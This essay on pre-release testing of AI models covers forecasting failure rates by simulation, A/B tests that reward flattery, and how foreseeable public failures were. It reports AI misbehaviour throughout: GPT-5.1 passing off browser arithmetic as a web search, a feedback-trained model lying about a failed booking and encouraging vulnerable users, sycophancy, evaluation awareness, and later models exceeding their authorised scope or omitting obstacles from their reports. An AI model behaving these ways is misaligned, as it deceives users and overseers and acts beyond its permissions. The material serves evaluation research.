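OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but OpenAI registered only the first set before the release, on 6 March 2026. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The researchers say that nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

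They then found two errors. One had made the Challenging Prompts look less accurate than they were. The other, a copying mistake, gave GPT-5.2's rate for contradicted facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look worse as a forecast. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

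| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against the Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The final result against the Challenging Prompts is just below the usual 5% significance threshold, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can't count as confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the results. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing corrections that weakened its own case.

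The accuracy figures also apply only to the conversations OpenAI included. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments and employees' conversations, and it studied only the "Thinking" versions of its models, which reason before they answer. OpenAI applied the same exclusions when it measured the real failure rates, so a forecast could score perfectly even if failures were much more common among people who upload files.

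### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did arithmetic in a browser and presented it as a web search, best illustrates both the method's strength and its weakness. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developer intended. It had the highest rate of all the misaligned behaviours OpenAI measured in these releases.

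OpenAI later had GPT-5.1 answer prefixes from GPT-5's conversations, and its automated audit flagged the behaviour as new. Searching the original conversations would not have revealed it, because GPT-5 had not behaved this way. The ordinary questions in those conversations were enough to elicit it from GPT-5.1.

But the simulation underestimated how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

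OpenAI attributes the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. This is plausible for a behaviour that depends on a browser tool. A simulation only has to trigger a failure a few times to reveal it, but has to trigger it as often as the real product does to measure its rate.

A developer could catch some of these errors before release by simulating the old model first, which needs no data from the new one. The old model's real failure rates are already known. If its simulated rate r_c(Y→Y) is far below its real rate r_c(Y), the environment is suppressing that failure, and the forecast for the new model is probably too low as well. The check would not be exact, because failure rates also vary within a single deployment.

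### WildChat as a public substitute

Only the developer has recent production traffic. To find out whether outsiders could use the method, OpenAI repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly showed which of two models would have a lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

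Single forecasts are much less reliable than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll tested five models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. An outsider can use WildChat to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a rate has doubled.

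The errors were much larger for the six failures linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, but Sheahan and Carroll don't explain how they calculated the factor of 37. It can't be on the same scale as the average error they report for all misaligned behaviour, a factor of 3.6. These six failures make up most of that group, so a factor of 37 for them would push the average above 3.6 even if every other forecast were perfect (a factor of 1). A separate statistical test also found significantly larger errors for these six, so the forecasts are worse for them, but it's unclear by how much.

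Outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

A model may also suspect that a WildChat conversation is a test. In experiments by Donnelly and colleagues, the original Qwen3.5-27B reasoned about being evaluated in response to 9.5% of WildChat prompts, compared with 7.5% of prompts from StrongREJECT, a standard test of harmful requests. They point out that WildChat's users were anonymous, which may have encouraged toxic messages, and that many of the users' attempts to get around safety rules resemble test prompts. Testers who use WildChat should therefore measure evaluation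 awareness instead of assuming that real prompts prevent it.

### Petri and other automated auditors

Automated auditing tools invent the conversations instead. Anthropic's Petri has a model hold multi-turn conversations with the model under test, in scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Another Anthropic tool, Bloom, starts from a description of one behaviour. An agent works out what the behaviour would look like and why it matters, then writes scenarios intended to produce it.

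These tools can test situations too rare to appear in a sample of real traffic, and Petri can follow up on the model's replies. But they use scenarios selected for being dangerous, so their failure rates don't predict how often the model will fail in real use. Invented scenarios can also look like tests to the model.

Despite these differences, Petri and WildChat rank models very similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

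Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the two tests agree. The same general tendency may govern a model's behaviour in both ordinary chats and dangerous situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common faults, such as false statements or poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious failures. Newer models may also do better on both tests. Scores for a specific behaviour, such as deception, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

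The comparison has other weaknesses. Some models on the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred their names from release dates. An OpenAI model judged OpenAI's own models. The ranking barely changed with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same biases.

Whichever tool they use, testers should measure a model's awareness of being tested as well as its behaviour. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did both for the UK AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company, then tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish these scenarios from real deployment.

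### Who has checked the results

The researchers who developed deployment simulation work for OpenAI, as do Sheahan and Carroll. OpenAI supplied the conversations, the models under test and the graders, and it has an interest in showing that its safety testing works. If the graders made the same mistakes before and after release, those mistakes would not show up as forecasting error. For example, if a grader missed half of all cases both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly, but both would be half the true rate.

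Outside discussion has added little. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* summarises the results without testing them. Its claim that the model doesn't realise it is being tested goes beyond OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI measured what a separate copy said when asked and what the model wrote in its reasoning, but a model can be aware of a test without either measure showing it. The forum thread on the paper contains a useful question about what triggers awareness, but no independent analysis.

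Outsiders can already repeat the WildChat part with released models and compare their results with the real rates OpenAI has published, though differences between their graders and OpenAI's would affect the comparison. An independent group could check the main claim only if OpenAI let it draw its own sample of production traffic, use its own graders, and register the forecasts before a release.

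## Reading A/B tests that reward pleasing the user

In an A/B test, real people use the new version for their own purposes, so the developer doesn't have to simulate use. The developer assigns users to versions at random and can therefore attribute a difference between the two groups to the version itself. The results can still mislead, as they did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### The April 2025 update

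OpenAI trained its updates to GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased the sycophancy further, and memory made it worse in some cases. OpenAI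 gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but three points lower on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer is ahead by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. Moving 0.1 of the weight to user ratings cuts its lead to 0.2. Two such changes put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so training favours flattery, although each change would have passed a test by itself.

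OpenAI launched the update because the offline evaluations and A/B test results were good, even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks did not include a sycophancy evaluation.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

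In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May, it promised the stricter launch checks already described, and said it would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected the effect to be small.

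### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November, was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that engineers had created many versions of the update. OpenAI chose the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests, then tried those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

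The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. But OpenAI had said in May that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the discussion began too late or OpenAI didn't count it as formal testing.

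OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG, which the company admitted was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

Apart from any problem with ratings, an A/B test can miss gradual changes because it compares a new version only with the current one. If five updates in a row each make sycophantic answers 20% more common, the last version gives about 2.5 times as many as the original, although no single comparison looks alarming. Developers can catch the cumulative increase by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

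### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A rating records whether someone approved of an answer when they clicked. Any harm from the answer may come later, affect someone else, or go unnoticed by the user.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, that measured approval and harm in the same people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic for only some of them.

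Participants who received the sycophantic replies rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was about 13% higher. But they became more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live conversations and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

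A company that collected only the ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version, but those ratings left out the person waiting for an apology. Participants may not have noticed the flattery, since they often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair".

The experiments measured what people intended to do about the conflict but not whether they did it. They also lacked a neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying praise. A developer reading an A/B test would see the more critical version lose in either case.

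*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Automated classifiers flagged conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt the model's moral judgements as their own, or hand over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

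The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had already occurred. Ratings were substantially below average when people had acted on the model's advice or adopted its moral judgements against their own values. These users often expressed regret, for example about sending a message the model had written for them. But ratings were above average when people had adopted a false belief. This fits the idea that ratings reflect harm only if the user recognises it before rating.

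The study can't prove that these answers caused the higher ratings. Users chose which conversations to rate, and people who ask a chatbot to settle their personal problems may give higher ratings in general. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a high rating may reflect something else in it. Anthropic estimates that severe potential for such harm appears in only roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

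### Training on ratings, then judging by them

Suppose a new version's gain in approval, R, has two parts, a gain Q from better answers and a gain F from flattery. Ratings show only the sum, R = Q + F. If Q and F vary independently across candidate versions, with normal distributions centred on zero, then the flattery to expect in a version with gain R is

R × σ_F² / (σ_Q² + σ_F²),

where σ_Q and σ_F are the standard deviations of the two parts. If both vary equally, half the winner's lead comes from flattery. If flattery varies twice as much as quality, its share is four fifths. Training on ratings probably pushes in that direction, because praising a user is easier to learn than giving better advice.

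An A/B test scored by the same kind of rating used in training can't show how much of the rating reflects quality and how much reflects flattery. A larger test measures the rating more precisely but still doesn't separate the two. If training has taught the model to flatter, the flattery raises its score and looks like an improvement. OpenAI's ratings-based reward and its A/B test both had this limitation, so the good test result was much weaker confirmation than it seemed. Choosing the most popular of several versions applied the same preference again.

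Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated an extreme form of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

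In a second setting, simulated users told the model about harmful desires, such as returning to drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An A/B test of that model could show higher average approval and good answers for 98% of users. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

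The attempted remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but could improve the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

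The users were all simulated, and these results depend on the researchers having programmed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a small group whose ratings reward it for doing so, but it doesn't show how many real users would give such ratings.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides a milder example with real users. The researchers trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, then compared two trained versions with the original in live use, with at least a million prompts for each. The more weight they gave to the reactions in training, the more reactions the chatbot received. But the most heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The reaction count did not reveal this problem, which the researchers noticed when they examined the responses by hand.

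Instead of using ratings directly, developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. Stronger selection made little difference to the share of disempowering answers. So this preference model didn't strongly favour such answers, as users' ratings appear to, but it didn't reduce them much either. The grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

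### What 100,000 ratings can detect

Suppose 100,000 people rate the old version and 100,000 rate the new one, and approval rises from 70% to 71%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100,000 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 100,000) ≈ 0.20 percentage points.

The rise is 4.9 times as large. If the versions were equally popular, chance would produce a gap that big about once in a million tests. The result would still be clear if the ratings came from only 20,000 people in each group, with each person giving five ratings that were somewhat alike.

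Now suppose graders also check 100,000 answers from each version for a serious harm, and find 5 cases with the old version and 10 with the new one. If the true rates were equal, each of the 15 cases would be equally likely to come from either version, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur 30% of the time. The harm may have doubled, but the difference could also be due to chance. Even if the true rate did double from 5 to 10 per 100,000, a test of this size would fail to detect the increase at the usual 5% significance level more than four times in five.

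The number of answers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

| Change from the old version to the new | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Approval rises from 70% to 71% | about 33,000 |
| Sycophantic answers rise from 10% to 15% | about 700 |
| A harm doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000 | about 470,000 |
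| A harm doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000 | about 2.4 million |

A developer can detect a rare harm through an A/B test only by letting it happen to people. A rate of 5 per 100,000 is realistic for a serious failure, and close to the rate at which OpenAI's graders later found GPT-5.4 reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily collect 470,000 answers from each version. But if the new version doubled the rate of harm, its answers would include about 47 cases, roughly 24 more than the old version's.

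But sample size doesn't explain the April 2025 failure. Users noticed the flattery within days, so it must have been common. If the rate of flattery had risen by about the five percentage points in the table, graders could have detected the increase by checking fewer than a thousand answers per version.

A clear rise in approval can also occur without users liking the product more, because most people never rate an answer. Suppose 70,000 pleased users and 30,000 displeased ones rate the old version, so approval is 70%. The new version pleases the same number of people, but its warmth makes them 5% more likely to click thumbs-up. It then gets 73,500 thumbs-up and still 30,000 thumbs-down, which raises approval to 71%. That rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, although nobody likes the product more. To rule this out, developers can ask a random sample of users for a rating and see whether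 the difference remains among those who answer.

### Why A/B tests are still worth running

An A/B test is often a developer's only evidence from real users before the full launch. Staff, simulated users and replayed conversations are imperfect substitutes for people who ask their own questions, misunderstand the answers in their own ways, and decide whether to continue.

Random assignment is just as valuable. If a developer launches a model to everyone and complaints rise that week, the cause could be the model, a news story or the start of the school term. An A/B test exposes both groups to the same outside events. It also limits the damage from a bad version, which reaches only a small share of users.

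Ratings contain useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a model that gives wrong answers or refuses harmless requests will probably get many of them. A developer who ignored ratings would risk releasing a model that its own experts liked but that annoyed other users.

Cheng and colleagues used the same basic design as an A/B test, randomly assigning participants to one of two versions. Their experiments revealed the harm because they asked about more than satisfaction. The live conversations had 800 participants, a tiny number by the standards of a large technology company. A developer could pay consenting adults to repeat the study with each important update before testing the update on ordinary users.

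### Results that can stop a launch

The most direct remedy is to choose separate measures of harm before the test and block the launch if any of them gives a bad result, however high the approval. Sycophancy can be measured without live users. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the 11 models they tested affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. OpenAI could have given such posts to the old and new versions and compared their answers to each one. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

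A rule that blocks a launch only if harm shows a statistically significant rise is weak for rare harms, because a small test will almost never show one. If graders find five cases with each version, the 95% confidence interval still allows the new version's rate to be more than four times the old one's. A better rule requires the developer to show that any increase is below a stated limit. For the rarest harms, an A/B test would have to be impractically large to show that, so developers should rely on tests aimed at the people and conversations most at risk.

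Separate measures cover only the harms someone has thought of. They can also stop being useful if the developer trains the model to do well on them, as in the booking experiment, where filtering out one kind of dishonesty led to a subtler kind. The developer should therefore keep at least one measure out of training, and someone should regularly read a sample of the answers that pass.

Longer comparisons would reveal some effects that a single rating misses. People may enjoy praise at first but tire of it within days, which could help explain why people in the A/B test liked HH while many vocal users soon hated it. OpenAI said it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

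A longer test can still mislead if dissatisfied users leave during it, because average approval among those who remain will rise. If 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 100 of the other 300 stop using the product, approval rises from 70% to 78%, although nobody has become happier. The developer should track everyone originally assigned to each version, including those who left.

Frequent use is equally ambiguous, since people may return because a product is useful or because they depend on it. OpenAI and researchers at MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, but it is reason enough not to count every return visit as a success. Some of the safety researchers suggested encouraging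 people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months, partly because some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed.

Delayed ratings would help with advice whose results take time to appear. A week after a conversation about a quarrel or a job offer, developers could ask the user whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. Claude users who regretted acting on its advice gave low ratings, which suggests that people will report a bad outcome once they recognise it.

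Few people will answer such a question. If 2% of 100,000 users in each group reply, the test has 2,000 answers per version and can reliably detect only changes of about four percentage points or more. Those who had the worst experience may be the least likely to reply. Asking later doesn't help if users still believe what the model told them. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted a false belief continued to express it rather than regret. The developer also can't ask the friend or partner on the other side of the quarrel.

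Expert testers can object to something that no statistic yet measures. But their judgement is partly a matter of taste, and if every complaint about tone could permanently block an update, the company would release very little. A workable compromise is to pause the launch until someone has tested the objection. If a tester says the model validates people too much, colleagues can write a few hundred prompts in which validation would be wrong and compare how the old and new versions respond. That would probably take days, and the company would then have a measurement of the tester's concern that a good A/B result couldn't automatically override.

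Testers should also record their verdict before they see the A/B results. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's team was assessing a version that users had already preferred, which makes it harder for testers to object and easier for others to dismiss their objections.

Commercial pressure makes all of these remedies harder to apply. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A team with that target has a strong reason to welcome any version that brings people back more often, so the people who judge the harm measures should not be responsible for meeting the target.

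## Deciding whether to release: known, knowable and unforeseeable failures

After the tests, someone at the company has to decide whether to launch. If a failure later becomes public, how fair it is to blame that decision depends on what the company knew when it made it, or could easily have found out.

### Four classes of failure

| Class | Meaning | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen and released** | Testers or trial users met the failure in this model, and the company launched it anyway | A test log, tester's warning or user complaint from before the launch |
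| **Known but untested** | People knew about this type of failure, but the launch tests didn't look for it | An earlier incident, published research or internal discussion, and a test plan with no matching test |
| **Discoverable** | Nobody thought of it, but an affordable test would have revealed it | A successful reproduction that uses only what the developer had before launch |
| **Unforeseeable** | No affordable test could have revealed it before people used the product | Evidence that the cause arose only after launch |

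Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was probably discoverable before release, since OpenAI later reproduced it with conversations that predated the model. A failure should count as already known only if a tester could have written a test for it from an earlier description. Reward hacking in general was already well known, but if a description that broad counted, so would "the model may behave badly", which covers every failure.

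Sometimes a developer tests for a known type of failure and the test misses it. Such a failure is discoverable if a better test was practical. The logs can therefore be evidence for or against the developer, but outsiders rarely see them.

The classes describe what a company could have known, not whether it was wrong to launch. Every model has known faults, and releasing a model with a minor, disclosed fault can be reasonable. Skipping the test for a known and severe type of harm may be much worse than that.

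### The complaints about Bing's chatbot

On 23 November 2022, about eleven weeks before Microsoft launched its new Bing, a user in India complained on the company's support forum about a chatbot code-named Sydney. The user had told it that a robot called Sophia was superior, then threatened to report it for rudeness. The Decoder quotes the chatbot's reply, which called the user "irrelevant and doomed" and said nobody would listen.

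Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reports that another user asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative on the forum didn't seem to know which product the users meant. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, at first wrote that a year of trials in several markets had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints.

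Microsoft said in its defence that the trial in India, which began in late 2020, used earlier models. If so, the complaints don't prove that anyone had seen the launched model fail. But Microsoft didn't say which model was running in November 2022, either in that statement or in a similar one to Digital Trends.

This type of failure was already known from the complaints and from a Twitter bot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016, less than 24 hours after releasing it, because it had begun posting racist and sexist messages. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the company had studied the new chatbot's potential harms and built special measurements for them, but he didn't say whether these covered hostility towards users. Without the test plan and the model's version history, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft didn't test for the failure, tested for it and missed it, or saw it and released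 the chatbot anyway.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said after the chatbot's long conversation with Kevin Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). The Indian complaint is evidence against this, at least for the insults. A tester could easily have contradicted the chatbot and threatened to report it. The declarations of love came in a much longer conversation, but Microsoft could have paid staff to talk to the chatbot for two hours.

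Reading the complaints would have taken even less effort, though finding them requires some care. The forum post's title, as given in Willison (2023), misspells the code name as "Sidney", so a search of titles for the correct spelling would have missed it.

### Bard, Grok's image editing and GPT-4o

Press reports in 2023 described warnings from Google staff about Bard, the company's rival to ChatGPT. Bard's tendency to state falsehoods was at least a known type of failure. Meta had already taken down a science chatbot that produced a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned in December 2022 that nobody should rely on ChatGPT for anything important.

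Google responded by presenting Bard as an experiment. That may have made some users more careful, but it doesn't change what the company knew. The warnings would show that Google saw specific failures and released Bard anyway only if they described answers from the version it launched and reached the people who decided to release it. Press accounts of staff opinion can't establish this without the test results and a record of the decision.

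In January 2026, people used Grok's image editing to make sexualised pictures of real people from ordinary photographs, without their consent. xAI responded by restricting such edits. Fake sexual images had been a well-known misuse of image software for years, so a competent reviewer would have thought of this risk almost immediately. Testing for it would also have taken little effort. Testers could have requested 20 such edits using photographs of consenting adults, and if the tool complied with one request in five, they would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one succeed. Only internal records could show whether xAI skipped this test or ran it and released the tool anyway.

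The GPT-4o update is better documented because OpenAI published its own account. The company said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", yet it had no launch test for it, so the failure was known but untested. Some employees told The New York Times that staff were already describing the flattery in their Slack channel before the launch on 24 April. If so, OpenAI released the update after employees had seen the failure. The dates of those messages would show whether they had.

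OpenAI accepted that launching was the wrong call, but also argued that real use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. That is true in general, but it is a weak excuse in the case of flattery, because OpenAI's researchers had discussed it and other researchers had already built tests for it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that didn't happen

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

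According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't name.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the difficulty of making an agent persistent enough to overcome obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. A developer that measured only completed tasks would probably have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

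OpenAI already had relevant tests. The table of contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, lists evaluations of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. With the previous model's results as a baseline, testers can measure a decline instead of relying on a feeling that something is wrong. The testers of the GPT-4o update had no such measurement.

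OpenAI was under unusual pressure to show caution, however. It faced scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, and days earlier it had paused tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions. A company under less pressure might have decided differently on the same results.

OpenAI went ahead with other models in the same generation. On 26 October it published a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 17 November, 50 days after the Journal's report, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

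The new model still has a related fault. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI says it is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

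So OpenAI saw this failure before release and released the model with it, although it disclosed the problem. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, one of which was also poor reporting to the user. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2, but the press accounts give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't compare the two models or tell how much of this failure OpenAI was willing to accept.

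thezvi argues that similar scores actually mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the tasks to become harder. The safety report gives some support for the first part, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. But that alone doesn't show that its behaviour outside the tests is worse.

### Why public cases give a distorted picture

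When testing catches a problem, the developer usually fixes or drops the model and the public never hears of it, though GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare exception. Users who encounter a problem that testing missed can publish it themselves.

Suppose that in one year developers build 100 models, each with one serious fault. Testing catches 95 of the faults, and the developers disclose only one of those. The other five faults reach the public, and all five make the news. Someone who counts the published cases would find that testing missed five faults out of six, or 83%, when it actually missed 5%.

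This selection bias affects every case in the news, so a list of them can show how testing fails but not how often. There is also a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Some failures escape testing and never become public, because they are rare, happen in private conversations, or harm people who don't realise the model was responsible. If ten more faults in the example had escaped unnoticed, testing would have missed 15 of 110, or about 14%.

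Developers could show more accurately how well testing before release works by publishing how many candidate models they rejected in a year, which test or warning led to each rejection, and how many serious faults they found only after release. They could do this without giving details of unreleased products.

### A fair test of foreseeability

People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. This hindsight bias makes almost any failure look obvious. The Indian complaint now looks like a clear warning, but a Microsoft employee in January 2023 would have had to pick it out from everything else on the forum.

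Developers can benefit from hindsight too. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The people who ran that test knew what the attack looked like, so their result is stronger evidence about a repeat of the same attack than about one that nobody has seen.

A fairer way to judge foreseeability is to ask whether a competent reviewer could have named the failure from what was known on the day. An investigator can turn this into an experiment:

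1. Collect only documents from before the launch, including the product description, test results, complaints and published research. Leave in the irrelevant ones.
2. Give them to several reviewers who don't know what happened. If the case is famous, remove the names and change the details that would identify it.
3. Ask each reviewer to list the 20 failures most worth testing for, with a test for each.
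4. Have someone else judge whether any proposed test would have exposed the real failure, and what it would have cost.

The limit of 20 matters because a reviewer who may list 2,000 possible failures will probably include the one that occurred, but no company can test for them all. The failure was foreseeable if seven of ten reviewers propose a cheap test that would have caught it. If none does, a general method such as replaying real conversations might still have found the failure, but it's unfair to blame the company for not thinking of that particular one.

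It's hard to find reviewers who haven't heard of Bing's chatbot or the GPT-4o update. For future launches, developers can avoid this problem by having reviewers list the failures they predict before release, then comparing the lists with what happens. Over many launches, developers would also learn which reviewers are good at predicting failures.

### Pressure on testing time

Fortune reported on 8 February 2023 that the Bing and Bard chatbots had been rushed to market because of ChatGPT's popularity. Microsoft replied to such concerns that it had assessed its chatbot thoroughly, and Smith added that much of this work was unprecedented. These accounts could both be true, because a company can work hard on safety and still run out of time. The pace of the launch doesn't by itself prove that Microsoft skipped a test.

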